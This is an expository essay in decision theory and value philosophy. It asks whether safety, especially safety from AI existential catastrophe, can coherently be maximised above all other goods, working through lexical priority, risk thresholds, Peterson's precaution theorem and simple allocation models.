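# Maximising safety above all else: whether it is coherent and what it assumes about other goods

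## What it means to pursue one value to the maximum

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. Much of its concern is with existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Some people who take that danger seriously think society should put safety before everything else and pursue it as far as possible. Safety here means a low probability of losing something of value, which for AI is chiefly a low probability of existential catastrophe.

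Safety work, which aims to lower the probability of harm from AI, uses resources that could go to other things. A chip running an experiment on controlling an AI model cannot train a larger model at the same time, and a researcher cannot spend the same hours on safety and on capability research, which aims to make AI systems more able. Both kinds of work also compete with medicine, schooling and everything else people want. Concretely, the question is whether safety work should get every chip, every researcher and every hour of public attention.

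### Unconditional and conditional commitments

People who support pursuing one value to the maximum can mean quite different things, and asking what would make them stop helps to tell them apart. Nothing would stop someone with an unconditional commitment, who maximises the value whatever happens to other goods and whatever anyone learns. Someone with a conditional commitment gives the value maximal effort only while a stated condition holds.

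An unconditional commitment to safety can rest on any of three beliefs. The first is that safety is the only thing of value. The second is that welfare and knowledge have value too, but safety has lexical priority over them, which means that any gain in safety, however small, outweighs any loss in the rest. The third is that safety contains or secures all other goods, so a person who maximises it never really gives anything up.

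A conditional commitment puts all effort into safety work only while some condition holds. The condition may concern marginal return, the benefit from the next unit of a resource, so that the commitment lasts while the next chip or researcher does more good in safety work than anywhere else. It may be a risk threshold, such as an estimated probability of catastrophe above one in a thousand. Or it may be a state of knowledge, so that the commitment lasts until researchers have, for example, a reliable test for whether a model is hiding its aims.

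| Commitment | Welfare | Innovation | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional: safety is the only value | Has no value of its own | Matters only if it lowers risk | Matter only if they lower risk |
| Unconditional: safety has lexical priority | Has value, but only breaks ties between equally safe options | Has value, but the slightest added risk rules it out | May lose any function that costs any safety |
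| Unconditional: safety contains or secures other goods | Is part of safety or follows from it | Never truly conflicts with safety | Are among the conditions of safety |
| Conditional: while the marginal return is highest | Has value, but gains less from the next unit of resources | Has value, but gains less from the next unit of resources | Can compare returns and move resources back |
| Conditional: while risk exceeds a threshold | Can wait without lasting damage | Can resume later | Can estimate the risk and act on the estimate |
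| Conditional: until a stated state of knowledge | Can wait for as long as the research takes | Continues where the research needs it | Can judge when the knowledge is good enough |

The conditions can lead to different decisions in practice. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is high and safety researchers have run out of useful experiments. A person who goes by marginal return will then move the next chip to a hospital, while a person who goes by the risk threshold will keep it in safety research, where it does nothing. The threshold also needs some defence because safety work gets everything when the risk is slightly above one in a thousand but loses that claim when the risk is slightly below. A knowledge condition has a different weakness. If nobody could ever build the test for hidden aims, the condition for ending the commitment would never be met, and a person with that commitment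 would behave exactly like someone whose commitment is unconditional.

### One value or many

Whether safety could be the only value is a special case of the old dispute between monists and pluralists. Elinor Mason, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006), describes monists as claiming that there is one ultimate value and pluralists as claiming that there are several, which cannot be reduced to each other or to a "supervalue". Many utilitarians are monists who hold that only well-being or pleasure ultimately matters. The philosopher W. D. Ross was a pluralist who thought that people have several basic duties with nothing in common. Monism prevailed for most of the history of philosophy, but Blum finds only a few contemporary authors who defend it.

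Mason distinguishes two levels at which a theory of value can be pluralist. Foundational pluralists think there are several values at the most basic level. Almost everyone accepts the weaker claim that many different things are valuable at the level of ordinary choice, even if they are all valuable for the same underlying reason. A utilitarian can therefore care about safety, friendship and art, and spend heavily on any of them, while believing that each matters only for the well-being it produces.

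Safety is hard to defend as the only value. A monist has to show that the favoured value really is one thing, and Mason notes that "well-being" may be a convenient name for a group of things such as pleasure, health and a sense of achievement. If so, a theory that names well-being as the only value would not really be monist. Safety raises the same difficulty. In ordinary use it covers protection from death, injury, loss of property and damage to the environment, so someone who values all of these protections already values several things.

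Lexical priority fits pluralism better, and pluralists have an argument that seems to support it. John Stuart Mill held that intellectual pleasures can outweigh any quantity of bodily pleasure. Mason calls such a gap a discontinuity. If the two pleasures were the same sort of thing, enough of the lower one ought eventually to outweigh the higher, so the gap suggests two distinct values. The philosopher James Griffin described discontinuity as the possibility of wanting a certain amount of one thing more than any amount of another, which is much weaker than lexical priority. It would support protecting some adequate level of safety no matter how much of other goods had to be given up, but not making unlimited sacrifices for each small gain in safety above that level.

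Monists explain such gaps by diminishing marginal value, as Mason describes. Each additional doughnut gives less enjoyment than the one before, so no number of doughnuts adds up to very much, and we need not suppose that doughnuts and books belong on separate scales. On this account, safety's apparent absolute priority depends on how much we have of it and of other goods. Safety seems supreme when it is scarce and the other goods are plentiful, and it would stop seeming so if those amounts changed.

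A pluralist does not have to divide resources among the plural goods. Pluralism is a claim about how many values there are, and it leaves open how much the next unit of resources would add to each. A pluralist does need some way to compare unlike values. Mason reports several proposals, including Griffin's idea of a scale on which people can rank goods by their worth to a life even though no single value underlies the ranking. On any such scale, one use of the next unit may rank above every other use, and the same may be true of the unit after that.

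A person can value two goods and still spend almost everything on one of them. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) discusses people whose preferences have the quasilinear form U = f(x) + g(y), where x is spending on oneself and y is spending on moral goods. As spending grows, f flattens out, while g rises in an approximately straight line. If f(x) = √x and g(y) = y/20, an extra unit spent on oneself adds 1/(2√x) to utility, which falls to 1/20, the amount a unit of moral spending always adds, when x reaches 100. A person with these preferences spends the first 100 units on private wants and every later unit on the moral good, so 99% of a fortune of 10,000 goes to the moral good. MacAskill and Assadi doubt that people in a rich future would direct such spending at what is in fact good, but that doubt is about the content of people's preferences and doesn't affect the calculation.

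Some pluralists reject maximising altogether. Elizabeth Anderson argues that it is the wrong model for moral goods. Parents do not love an "aggregate child collective" in which they could trade one child for a gain to another, and on her view choosing well among goods means giving each its due. If she is right, no single good should receive all our resources, whatever the marginal returns. Her conclusion depends on a claim about how people ought to respond to values and does not follow merely from there being many values.

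Pluralism also changes how a person should regard what they give up by pursuing one value to the maximum. Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams held that one can make the right choice and still reasonably regret what it gave up, because the better option does not make up for the loss of the other. A pluralist who puts every researcher on safety work can therefore count the untreated diseases as a real loss, and always has a reason to move people back once the condition for the commitment no longer holds. Someone who holds that safety is the only value has no such reason, because on that view nothing of value has been lost.

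### Safety as protection of something else

Another objection to making safety supreme starts from what "safety" means. INSPQ, Quebec's public health institute, describes safety in *Definition of the concept of safety* as a state in which people control hazards "in order to preserve" health and well-being, and as a resource that people need to realise their aspirations. On this account, people want safety for the sake of other things. Hollnagel (2014) observes in *Is safety a subject for science?* that safety is usually defined by the accidents and losses that happen when it is absent. He thinks this is a mistake and would define safety by what happens when it is present.

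The objection to maximising safety above all else starts from the definition of safety as a low probability of losing something of value. By that definition, a world that contains nothing of value is perfectly safe, because nothing of value can be lost. Yet nobody who wants safety wants that world. They must therefore also want the things that safety protects, and safety gets its value from those things.

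A defender of safety could try to block the argument by saying that a world can be called safe only if it contains something of value. This rules out the empty world but not others that are nearly as bad. A small population kept sedated in deep shelters, for example, has something to lose and very little chance of losing it. To rule out the shelters, the defender has to require that people also have freedom, company and projects, and by adding any of these requirements admits that safety was not the only value.

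The definition of existential catastrophe also depends on a view of what is good. It counts the permanent loss of humanity's potential as a catastrophe, so an empty world would be one, and so would the sedated shelters if they were permanent. "Potential" can only mean potential for something good, so anyone who maximises safety in this sense has already taken a view about which futures are worth having. Disagreements about welfare and innovation then become disagreements about what would count as a drastic loss.

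Defining safety broadly enough to include those other goods does not stop them from conflicting. INSPQ's definition partly does this, since it lists social peace, equity and the protection of human rights and freedoms among the conditions of safety. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a strong world government that lowers the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0% but makes the whole future 5% less valuable, through lost diversity and more authoritarian control. If surviving without that government has a value of 1, declining it has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, and accepting it has an expected value of 1 × 0.95 = 0.95. If lost freedom counts as lost safety, we cannot tell which choice maximises safety until we weigh freedom against survival, and if it does not count, safety leaves out something of value.

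Safety does not by itself secure other goods. Survival is necessary for nearly everything else people want, which is a strong reason to protect it, but a society can survive and still lose a great deal. Everyday talk of putting safety first obscures this difference. In *Safety is our Top Priority?*, the risk management company DNV asks how an airline can put safety first when passengers also want a cheap, quick flight to their destination. An airline that ranked safety above all of those wants would not fly its aircraft.

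### Whether the concept of safety is consistent

Another worry is that "safety" may not name a single quantity that a person could maximise. Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, made this charge in the title of a 2012 paper in *Safety Science*, "Safety is an inherently inconsistent concept". A passage from the paper, reprinted in the trade magazine Process Industry Informer, lists "risk" and "precaution" among the central terms of safety research that need clarification. Other work by Hansson and his colleagues helps to identify the difficulties that matter to someone trying to maximise safety.

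People use "safe" to mean either free of all risk, in which case nothing is safe, or safe to some degree. The British accident prevention charity RoSPA says absolute safety is impossible because nobody can forecast the future precisely, and concludes that people have to weigh things up and choose as well as they can. In *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security*, Boholm, Möller and Hansson (2015) found that people often use "safe" comparatively in everyday language, which they take as evidence against reading it as an all-or-nothing term. Their finding helps the maximiser, because safety can only be maximised if it comes in degrees. But it also removes any natural stopping point, since there is nearly always something safer.

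A scale of safety also has to be defined for particular harms. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, points out that a designer has to specify what a product should be safe against, and asks how far a bridge builder's responsibility extends beyond the strength of the structure. One reason to include many harms is that designers can often solve problems that later users cannot, but no designer can foresee every use and misuse. The choice of harms matters because protection against one can increase another. For example, a locked door keeps out burglars but can trap residents in a fire. Calling the locked house both safer and less safe is a contradiction unless the harms are specified.

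In his doctoral thesis, *Safety and decision-making* (2006), Niklas Möller argues for a concept of safety that includes epistemic uncertainty, the degree to which people are unsure of their own knowledge. Suppose engineers put the yearly chance of failure at one in 10,000 for a bridge of a well-tested type, and at one in 20,000 for a new type they barely understand. Someone who wants the safer bridge has to weigh the new type's lower estimated risk against the stronger evidence behind the tested type's estimate.

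The standard reply to the charge of inconsistency is to define safety relative to listed goods. Peter Ladkin describes how the safety engineer Nancy Leveson defined safety as freedom from accidents or losses, and left users of the definition to specify what counts as a loss and how to measure it. They usually agree on the main losses, such as deaths, injuries, lost money and environmental damage. Once they have specified the losses, a scale of severity and a population, they can calculate risk as the probability of each loss multiplied by its severity. This removes the contradiction between protecting against the burglar and protecting against the fire, because both risks are part of the same calculation.

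This reply works, but it has a drawback for anyone who wants to maximise the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk observes that different measures of severity produce different measures of risk. If one policy leads to ten expected deaths and no pollution, and another to eight expected deaths and a ruined river, the second is safer by a list of harms that includes only deaths. Whoever writes the list therefore decides what the policy maximises, and anything left out is given no weight. A list with existential catastrophe as its only entry leaves out unemployment, surveillance and slow medical progress, except where these affect the chance of catastrophe.

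In *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (2022), Holden Karnofsky argued that maximising anything means putting everything else aside for it, which is a terrible idea for anyone who is not really sure they have picked the right thing. Karnofsky was then a funder of organisations in effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can. He expected people who maximised with conviction to break promises, shade the truth when that brought in donations, and make poor friends. He also thought that a dishonest minority of 20% could make honesty less worthwhile for the other 80%, because honesty works better where it is common.

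An obvious answer is that a competent maximiser would foresee this damage and keep the promises. Mason describes its general form, which separates the criterion of right action from the procedure for making decisions. On this view, an agent may do more good by not trying to calculate the good at every step. Karnofsky grants that broken trust would probably be bad for most goals his readers might hold, but he thinks that when a movement spreads its goal among many people, the spreading can itself damage the goal. He offers all this as intuition, without data, and says that effective altruists have mostly avoided the damage because they are moderate people. The argument applies most strongly to unconditional commitments, because the people who hold them have no procedure for discovering that the list was wrong. It also applies to conditional commitments for as long as the condition holds.

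### When the best share is 100%

The case for giving safety everything on the ground of marginal return can be put in a small model. Let x be the share of some budget that goes to safety work, from 0 to 1. The rest, 1 − x, goes to another good, which is worth one unit if it gets the whole budget. The probability of survival is

p(x) = 0.5 + 0.4x − 0.15x²

so survival is an even chance with no safety work and rises to 75% if safety work takes everything. The returns diminish: the first 1% of the budget adds about 0.4 percentage points to survival and the last 1% adds about 0.1. Let A be the value of the future if it survives. Since people enjoy neither good unless they survive, total expected value is

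V(x) = p(x)[A + (1 − x)]

The slope of this function gives the effect of moving a little more of the budget into safety work:

V′(x) = (0.4 − 0.3x)(A + 1 − x) − p(x)

The first term is the gain from better odds, and the second is the loss of the other good, weighted by the chance that anyone is there to enjoy it. The slope falls steadily as x rises from 0 to 1, reaching 0.1A − 0.75 at x = 1. If A exceeds 7.5, the slope is positive throughout, so even the last slice of the budget does more good in safety work than elsewhere, and the best share is 100%. Economists call this a corner solution, meaning that one use takes the whole budget even though the others also have value.

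| Value of the future if it survives (A) | Slope at x = 1 | Best share for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.725 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.65 | 23% |
| 2 | −0.55 | 47% |
| 5 | −0.25 | 86% |
| 7.5 | 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.25 | 100% |

Moving the last 1% of the budget into safety work raises the chance of survival from about 74.9% to 75%, a relative gain of roughly 0.13%. It also reduces the other good by 0.01 units, which is 0.1% of the total when A is 10 and 0.2% when A is 5. The gain exceeds the loss only in the first case, so the move is worth making there but not in the second.

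Someone who thinks that safety is the only value would maximise p(x) alone. Since p(x) rises all the way to x = 1, they would put 100% into safety work in every row of the table. When A is 10, someone who weighs marginal returns would make the same choice. When A is 5, putting everything into safety yields 3.75, about 0.5% less than the best possible 3.77. The choice becomes a serious mistake when there is little future value to protect. If A is 0.1, giving everything to safety work yields 0.075, while giving it nothing yields 0.55. This illustrates the argument that safety is derivative, because even a high probability of preserving the future is worth almost nothing when the future holds almost no value.

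The corner depends on an assumption about the other good, which is that its last unit is worth no more than its first. Many goods are unlike that. Replace 1 − x in the formula by a function g(1 − x) whose marginal value rises without limit as the good's share of the budget nears zero; the square root is one such function. The slope becomes

V′(x) = p′(x)[A + g(1 − x)] − p(x)g′(1 − x)

As x approaches 1, the first term approaches a finite number, while g′(1 − x) grows without limit and p(x) stays near 0.75. The slope therefore turns negative somewhere before x = 1, so no finite A makes 100% the best share. But the best share can still be very close to 100%. With the square root, it is about 92% when A is 10 and about 99.9% when A is 100. For people living on the remaining 0.1%, that would feel much the same as a share of 100%.

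Which version applies depends on what the budget covers. If it covers a society's whole output, the other good includes food, electricity and sleep, whose last units are worth almost anything. Safety researchers need these too, so p(x) would fall before x reached 1, and giving everything to safety work would make people less safe. If the budget covers only one company's chips, people get their food and medicine from elsewhere, so the marginal value of other uses of the chips has a ceiling, and giving 100% of them to safety work can be the best choice.

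## Absolute priority for safety when every option carries some risk

A person who gives safety lexical priority can also spend the whole budget on it, but without comparing marginal returns. *Morality Under Risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2018) describes an official with this ranking who has to decide whether self-driving cars may go slightly faster. Passengers would enjoy the ride more, but pedestrians might misjudge the speed of the quiet cars. The official believes no amount of enjoyment could justify a single pedestrian's death, so she considers enjoyment only when two options are equally safe.

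Some critics think that such a ranking contradicts itself, so nobody could follow it. Others think it is consistent but leads to choices that hardly anyone would accept. The official can answer the second objection by accepting those choices, but if the ranking were contradictory, she would have to abandon it.

### Whether the ranking is consistent

The official ranks her options by safety and compares enjoyment only when two options are equally safe, much as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when their first letters match. Her ranking is complete, since for any two options she can say which is better or that they are equally good. It is also transitive, meaning that if she ranks A above B and B above C, she ranks A above C. Given the first two rankings, A must be at least as safe as C. If A is safer, she ranks it above C. If A and C are equally safe, B must be as safe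 as both, so she ranked both pairs by enjoyment, and A has more of it than C.

The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that a lexical ranking may have no utility function, meaning no way to give each option a real number so that better options always get higher numbers. Suppose that safety and enjoyment can each take any value from 0 to 1, and that a utility function exists. At every level of safety, the option with full enjoyment gets a higher number than the option with none, which leaves a gap between the two numbers. The gaps for different levels of safety cannot overlap, because every option at a safer level must get a higher number. Each gap contains at least one fraction, so there must be at least as many fractions as levels of safety. But there are more levels of safety than fractions, because safety can take any real value from 0 to 1, so the function cannot exist.

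Debreu's result depends on safety varying continuously. If the official only had to count deaths, she could score each option by rating enjoyment from 0 to just under 1 and subtracting the number of deaths. One more death would then always lower the score by more than enjoyment could raise it. But she has to rank options by the probability of a death, which can take any value between 0 and 1, so no such score exists. This makes her ranking harder for economists to work with but not contradictory, because she can still compare any two options.

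Absolute priority for safety also conflicts with the continuity axiom, as Martin Smith explains in *How to Model Lexical Priority*. This is one of a few axioms in the standard theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy them all will choose as if maximising expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Continuity requires that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle. Suppose the outcomes are a fast ride, a slow ride and a pedestrian's death. The axiom then implies that there is some chance of a death so small that the official would be indifferent between the slow ride and a gamble that otherwise gives the fast one, but she gives safety absolute priority and so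 accepts no such chance.

In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed what form expected utility takes without the continuity axiom. The other axioms require that preferences form a complete and transitive order, and that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble never changes which is better. Someone whose preferences satisfy these axioms can give each outcome a vector, or list of numbers, instead of a single utility. She averages each number separately and compares the averages in dictionary order. Lee-Stronach illustrates this with invented values for the official's choice, where the first number stands for safety and the second for enjoyment.

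| Option | Pedestrians careless (5%) | Pedestrians careful (95%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the speed limit | −1,000, 1 | 0, 1 | −50, 1 |
| Keep the speed limit | −2, −1 | 0, −1 | −0.1, −1 |

She keeps to the speed limit because −0.1 is better than −50, so she doesn't need to compare the options' second numbers. Her ranking is therefore also consistent under risk.

Some critics of absolute priority have represented it by an infinite penalty, which causes a problem that vectors avoid. Martin Smith imagines a doctor who must choose between three drugs that would all cure a fatal disease, but have a 20%, a 1% and a one in 100 million chance of killing the patient by a bad reaction. Infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity, so with an infinite penalty the three drugs are equally bad and the doctor may give any of them. With vectors, their safety scores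 are −0.2, −0.01 and −0.00000001, so the doctor must give the third.

### Why the lower values hardly ever decide anything

If safety has absolute priority, enjoyment matters only when two options are exactly equally risky, which is very rare. A town choosing between a library and a swimming pool would find that they attract different amounts of traffic, so the risk of a fatal accident would differ, perhaps only in the ninth decimal place. The town would have to build the safer one, even if people wanted the other.

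Lee-Stronach changes the numbers in the official's case to show how strict the priority for safety is. In the new version, a higher speed limit would put pedestrians on their guard, leaving a 0.1% chance that they are careless, while the present limit makes them complacent, leaving a 45% chance. The safety scores are −1 for raising the limit and −0.9 for keeping it. The official still has to keep the present limit, and would have to even if the passengers enjoyed the faster ride a million times as much.

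*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) applies absolute priority to a whole budget. Derek Parfit had suggested that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. Almost anyone has some tiny chance of producing a masterpiece with enough training and pay. Huemer therefore argues that a donor who accepts Parfit's suggestion and counts even tiny chances should give everything to art and nothing to people whose lives are barely worth living. A government might likewise pay for police and roads only as far as artists need them. If safety took the place of art, the government would fund schools and hospitals only as far as they lowered the risk of catastrophe. Most people would reject that policy, but a government could follow it without contradicting itself.

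Absolute priority for safety is consistent, but the official can lose that consistency if she tries to give enjoyment more weight by treating nearly equal risks as equal. Suppose she ignores any difference in risk smaller than 0.1 percentage points, and options A, B and C carry risks of 0%, 0.08% and 0.16%, with each option more enjoyable than the last. She prefers B to A and C to B, because both differences in risk are too small to count. But she prefers A to C, because a difference of 0.16 points is large enough to count, so her preferences run in a circle.

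### A limit on acceptable risk

Another way to soften the priority is to set a risk threshold and let other goods count whenever the risk is below it. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Jackson and Smith (2006) argued against using this idea to defend absolutist theories, which forbid certain kinds of act whatever the consequences. In their example, a skier is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier. An absolutist might hold that one ought to kill someone attempting murder but must never kill an innocent person, however many lives it would save. The person with the gun does not know whether the skier is acting on purpose.

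If any chance of innocence rules out shooting, the same reasoning will rule out nearly every act, since almost anything has some chance of breaking a moral rule. If only certainty rules it out, the prohibition will never apply, because nobody is ever certain. That leaves a limit somewhere in between, such as 1% or 10%. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, sets out the argument against the limit, which adds a second skier:

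1. Two skiers on separate slopes each threaten a different group of ten people.
2. Each skier has the same chance of being innocent, just below the limit, and the two chances are independent.
3. The chance that the first skier is innocent is below the limit, so one ought to shoot the first skier. For the same reason, one ought to shoot the second.
4. If p is the chance that each is innocent, the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − (1 − p)², which is above the limit.
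5. So one ought not to shoot both.

A person cannot obey both step 3 and step 5. Jackson and Smith also imagine a marksman who could hit both skiers with one bullet. That single act would carry a risk above the limit, so the marksman would apparently be allowed to kill both skiers with two bullets but not with one.

A limit on the risk of catastrophe can give different results depending on how projects are grouped. Suppose the limit is 1%, and a government is considering two independent projects that each carry a risk of 0.8%. It may approve either project alone, but the chance that neither causes a catastrophe is 0.992 × 0.992 = 0.984064, so the two together carry a risk of 1.59%. A parliament that applied the limit to each bill could pass the projects in separate bills but would have to reject a single bill containing both.

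Huemer extended the argument from moral prohibitions to every ranking with lexical priority. Suppose one option would certainly produce a large amount of a lesser good but might violate the higher value, while the other would neither produce that good nor risk the violation. Someone with lexical priorities can refuse the first option at any positive probability of violation, only when the violation is certain, or above some limit. Refusing every risk in every choice would rule out every option, although lawmakers have written zero-risk rules for single hazards. Someone who refused only certain violations would never give safety priority.

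Limits also cause problems when the higher value is a reason to act. In Huemer's example, a donor has $20,000, and each of two artists needs $10,000 to keep working. Each artist's chance of producing a masterpiece is just below the donor's limit, so each $10,000, considered separately, should go to the poor. But the chance that at least one of them produces a masterpiece is above the limit, so the donor should support both. Someone funding safety work could face the same problem with two projects that each have a 0.8% chance of preventing a catastrophe.

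Whether such cases involve a contradiction depends on what the rule requires. Nobody can follow a rule that requires each act and forbids doing both, but a rule that only permits each act may be consistent. In an example Huemer mentions, a technician can defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue wire, but the bomb explodes if both are cut, so cutting one makes it wrong to cut the other. Under a limit on single acts, however, each act is permissible whether or not one also does the other, and Huemer thinks that two acts permissible in this way must be permissible together.

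The official can avoid the conflict by applying the limit to her total risk. Once she has approved one project with a risk of 0.8%, she may not approve the other. This makes her rule consistent but has odd results. Huemer imagines courts that convict only when the probability of innocence is a thousandth of the limit, which is one in 100,000 per trial if the limit is 1%. After about a thousand convictions, the chance that the courts have punished at least one innocent person passes 1%, and they have to stop convicting anyone. It is also unclear whose acts should count towards the total. If everyone's acts count, what the official may approve depends on what strangers have already done. Counting only her own acts may force her to refuse a power station that a newly appointed colleague could approve.

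For existential catastrophe, though, the total risk is what matters, because a society can suffer only one. A risk of 0.1% a year is well below a limit of 1%, but it adds up to about 9.5% over a century.

This also weakens the reply by Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008), which defends a limit that protects individuals. In their view, each skier has a right against too high a risk of wrongful death, but the two skiers have no such right as a group, so it is permissible to shoot both. But an existential catastrophe would strike the same people whichever project caused it, so each of them faces the full 1.59% risk.

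Individual limits have strange results even when the risks fall on different people. Huemer describes a soldier who can end a just war in several ways, each of which would save far more lives than it took. With a limit of 10% per person, he may not shoot a man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, but he may let a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a million innocent people inside, because each inhabitant faces a risk of only 10%. The rule is consistent, but hardly anyone would think the soldier should follow it.

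Tarsney's own solution is to judge each choice separately and permit any combination of permissible choices. A marksman who hits both skiers with one bullet then makes two choices, provided the marksman could also have shot either skier alone. Tarsney concedes that it is counterintuitive that shooting becomes wrong if the marksman can hit only both skiers or neither, since there is then just one choice. The solution is also poor for anyone concerned about safety, because it doesn't limit the total risk. A government that approved a thousand independent projects, each with a 0.8% risk of catastrophe, would follow the rule every time and have a 99.97% chance of causing at least one catastrophe.

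The choice of limit also needs a justification. Tarsney derives a limit from stochastic dominance, the principle that people should not choose an option if another gives them at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some level. He imagines someone who wants to go to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. If keeping a promise ranks above every pleasure and breaking one ranks below every loss, painting dominates the game exactly when the probability that the promise was made is at least one half. A 50% limit is far too loose for catastrophes. Tarsney grants that it also seems too loose for serious prohibitions, such as the one against punishing innocent people, and he leaves room for stricter rules on other grounds.

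Huemer would give up lexical priority. If a harm that is certain to occur has a finite weight W, a probability p of that harm has weight p × W. The risk from each of the two projects then has weight 0.008W, and the combined risk has weight of about 0.016W, so nothing changes abruptly as risks accumulate. If W is enormous, safety would still outweigh convenience or profit in nearly every conflict. But a large enough benefit could outweigh safety, which the official denies.

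### Ways to keep the priority

Lee-Stronach thinks the official can keep her ranking if she leaves very unlikely possibilities out of her calculation. In his example, she drops any possibility that is less than 1/99 as likely as the most likely alternative. When the higher speed limit leaves only a 0.1% chance that pedestrians are careless, she ignores that chance. The safety scores become 0 for raising the limit and −0.9 for keeping it, so she raises it.

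Lee-Stronach justifies ignoring small risks on grounds of safety itself. Officials have limited time and imperfect information, and those who investigate every far-fetched danger will make slower and less accurate decisions about the likely ones. The right cut-off for ignoring a risk is the one that gives the best expected result for safety when officials follow it as a rule. The argument is good when applied to busy officials, but Lee-Stronach admits that it is weaker for more capable decision-makers, who could handle tiny probabilities without neglecting anything else.

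Ignoring small risks can also make the answer depend on how the official describes them. Martin Smith gives a related warning that such cut-offs can destabilise decision theory. Suppose that a plan has a 5% risk of catastrophe, made up of 100 separate ways to fail with a probability of 0.05% each. An official who considers the failures one at a time will ignore all of them, while one who groups them together will count the full 5%. Lee-Stronach answers that the official has to decide how to group the possibilities before she applies the cut-off. For a danger that threatens everyone equally, such as a nuclear disaster, he suggests that she may care only about the total chance that it happens, whatever the cause. That gives her a single consistent calculation, but she must first judge which risks belong together.

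Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, defend absolute priorities with ordinary expected utility theory. Their example is the view that one should save a life rather than prevent any number of mild headaches. In Lee-Stronach's thesis, each additional headache cured adds less value than the last, and the total approaches a ceiling but never reaches it. If the ceiling is 10 and a life is also worth 10, saving the life is always better when the outcomes are certain. But a 1% chance of saving the life is worth only 0.1, which is less than the value of a batch of headache cures worth about 5.

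The same method can produce a limit on risk without a separate rule. Suppose that a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000 units of value and that the total value of all lesser goods is always below 10. A 1% risk of catastrophe is then an expected loss of 10, so no quantity of lesser goods can justify it, while a large enough quantity can justify any smaller risk. In general, the limit is the upper bound on the value of lesser goods divided by the loss from the catastrophe. All the values are finite and the continuity axiom holds.

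Combined projects remain a problem for this defence. Suppose each of the government's two projects carries a 0.8% risk, which counts as a loss of 8, and brings benefits worth 9. Each is worth doing by itself, but together their risk counts as a loss of about 15.9, and their benefits cannot exceed 10. A government that judges whole plans will approve only one project, which is consistent, but a government that judges each project separately will approve both. Lee-Stronach says that the defence works only with a principled account of whether to judge single acts or sequences of them. Martin Smith objects to the ceiling itself, since it gives one person's headache less weight merely because many others have headaches too.

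An official who believes safety has absolute priority has a further reason to reject this defence. It reproduces her choices when outcomes are certain, but it allows a large enough benefit to justify some risk of catastrophe. Outcomes are never certain in real decisions, so she would be making the trade-offs she set out to avoid.

### Peterson's theorem about precaution

Regulators have a related rule in the precautionary principle, which in the wording of the United Nations' Rio Declaration means that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson examined a stricter version. It requires that if one act is more likely than another to lead to a fatal outcome, and the fatal outcomes are equally bad, people should prefer the less dangerous act. Peterson argued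 that nobody can combine this rule with three other axioms:

- **Dominance:** If one act turns out at least as well as another in every possible state of the world, the decision-maker does not prefer the other.
- **Archimedes:** If the non-fatal prospects of an act get worse, some reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome makes up for it exactly.
- **Total order:** The decision-maker can rank all the acts, and the ranking never runs in a circle.

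The precautionary rule conflicts with the Archimedean axiom. Suppose one factory has a 2% risk of a fatal accident, and a second is less productive but safer. The axiom implies that the two factories are equally good when the second has some lower risk, perhaps 1.5%. But under the precautionary rule, the second factory is better whenever its risk is below 2%, including at 1.5%.

Peterson's theorem therefore shows that the rule is inconsistent only with the axioms taken together. The official can keep dominance and total order and reject Archimedes, which expresses much the same idea as continuity. Bartha and DesRoches (2021) took this route in *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities*. They give each outcome two numbers. The first is −1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, and the second is an ordinary utility. Stefánsson, in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of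 the precautionary principle*, agrees that their model satisfies every axiom of expected utility theory except continuity.

In a 2017 reply to Peterson, Thomas Boyer-Kassem objected that the Archimedes axiom assumes people can compare fatal and non-fatal outcomes, which may be incommensurable. He also argued that Peterson's treatment of uncertainty was not general enough and that the strict rule did not state the precautionary principle properly. He conjectured that the principle could still be a coherent decision rule, but did not prove it. Only some of this helps the official. She can agree that no benefit offsets a fatality, but she cannot easily object to Peterson's wording of the rule, because she accepts the rule as he words it.

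Stefánsson raises a different problem, about where catastrophe begins. Suppose a government deciding on a lockdown counts some number of intensive-care patients as catastrophic, and its experts expect at most one fewer than that. The government may then weigh the economic benefits of staying open. But if a single unreliable expert predicts that the number will be reached, there is some chance that the expert is right, and no economic benefit can justify staying open. Such a sharp boundary is implausible, though not inconsistent. If the government instead makes the boundary vague, it may accept one extra patient at each of many steps, each time for some economic gain, and end up with a policy that it ranks below its starting point. That circular ranking is inconsistent. Or the government may find that it can permit neither option, which is a problem but not an inconsistency.

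Stefánsson finds a similar problem with the probability of human extinction, even though extinction itself either happens or does not. Before the physics laboratory CERN started its Large Hadron Collider in 2008, a few critics feared that it would create a black hole and destroy humanity. Stefánsson thinks CERN was right to go ahead, but could not have been absolutely certain that the critics were wrong. If preventing extinction had absolute priority, any chance of it would have been enough to cancel the experiment. Under a rule that treats risks below a precise cut-off as negligible, one more dissenting scientist could have changed the decision, however great the experiment's potential benefits.

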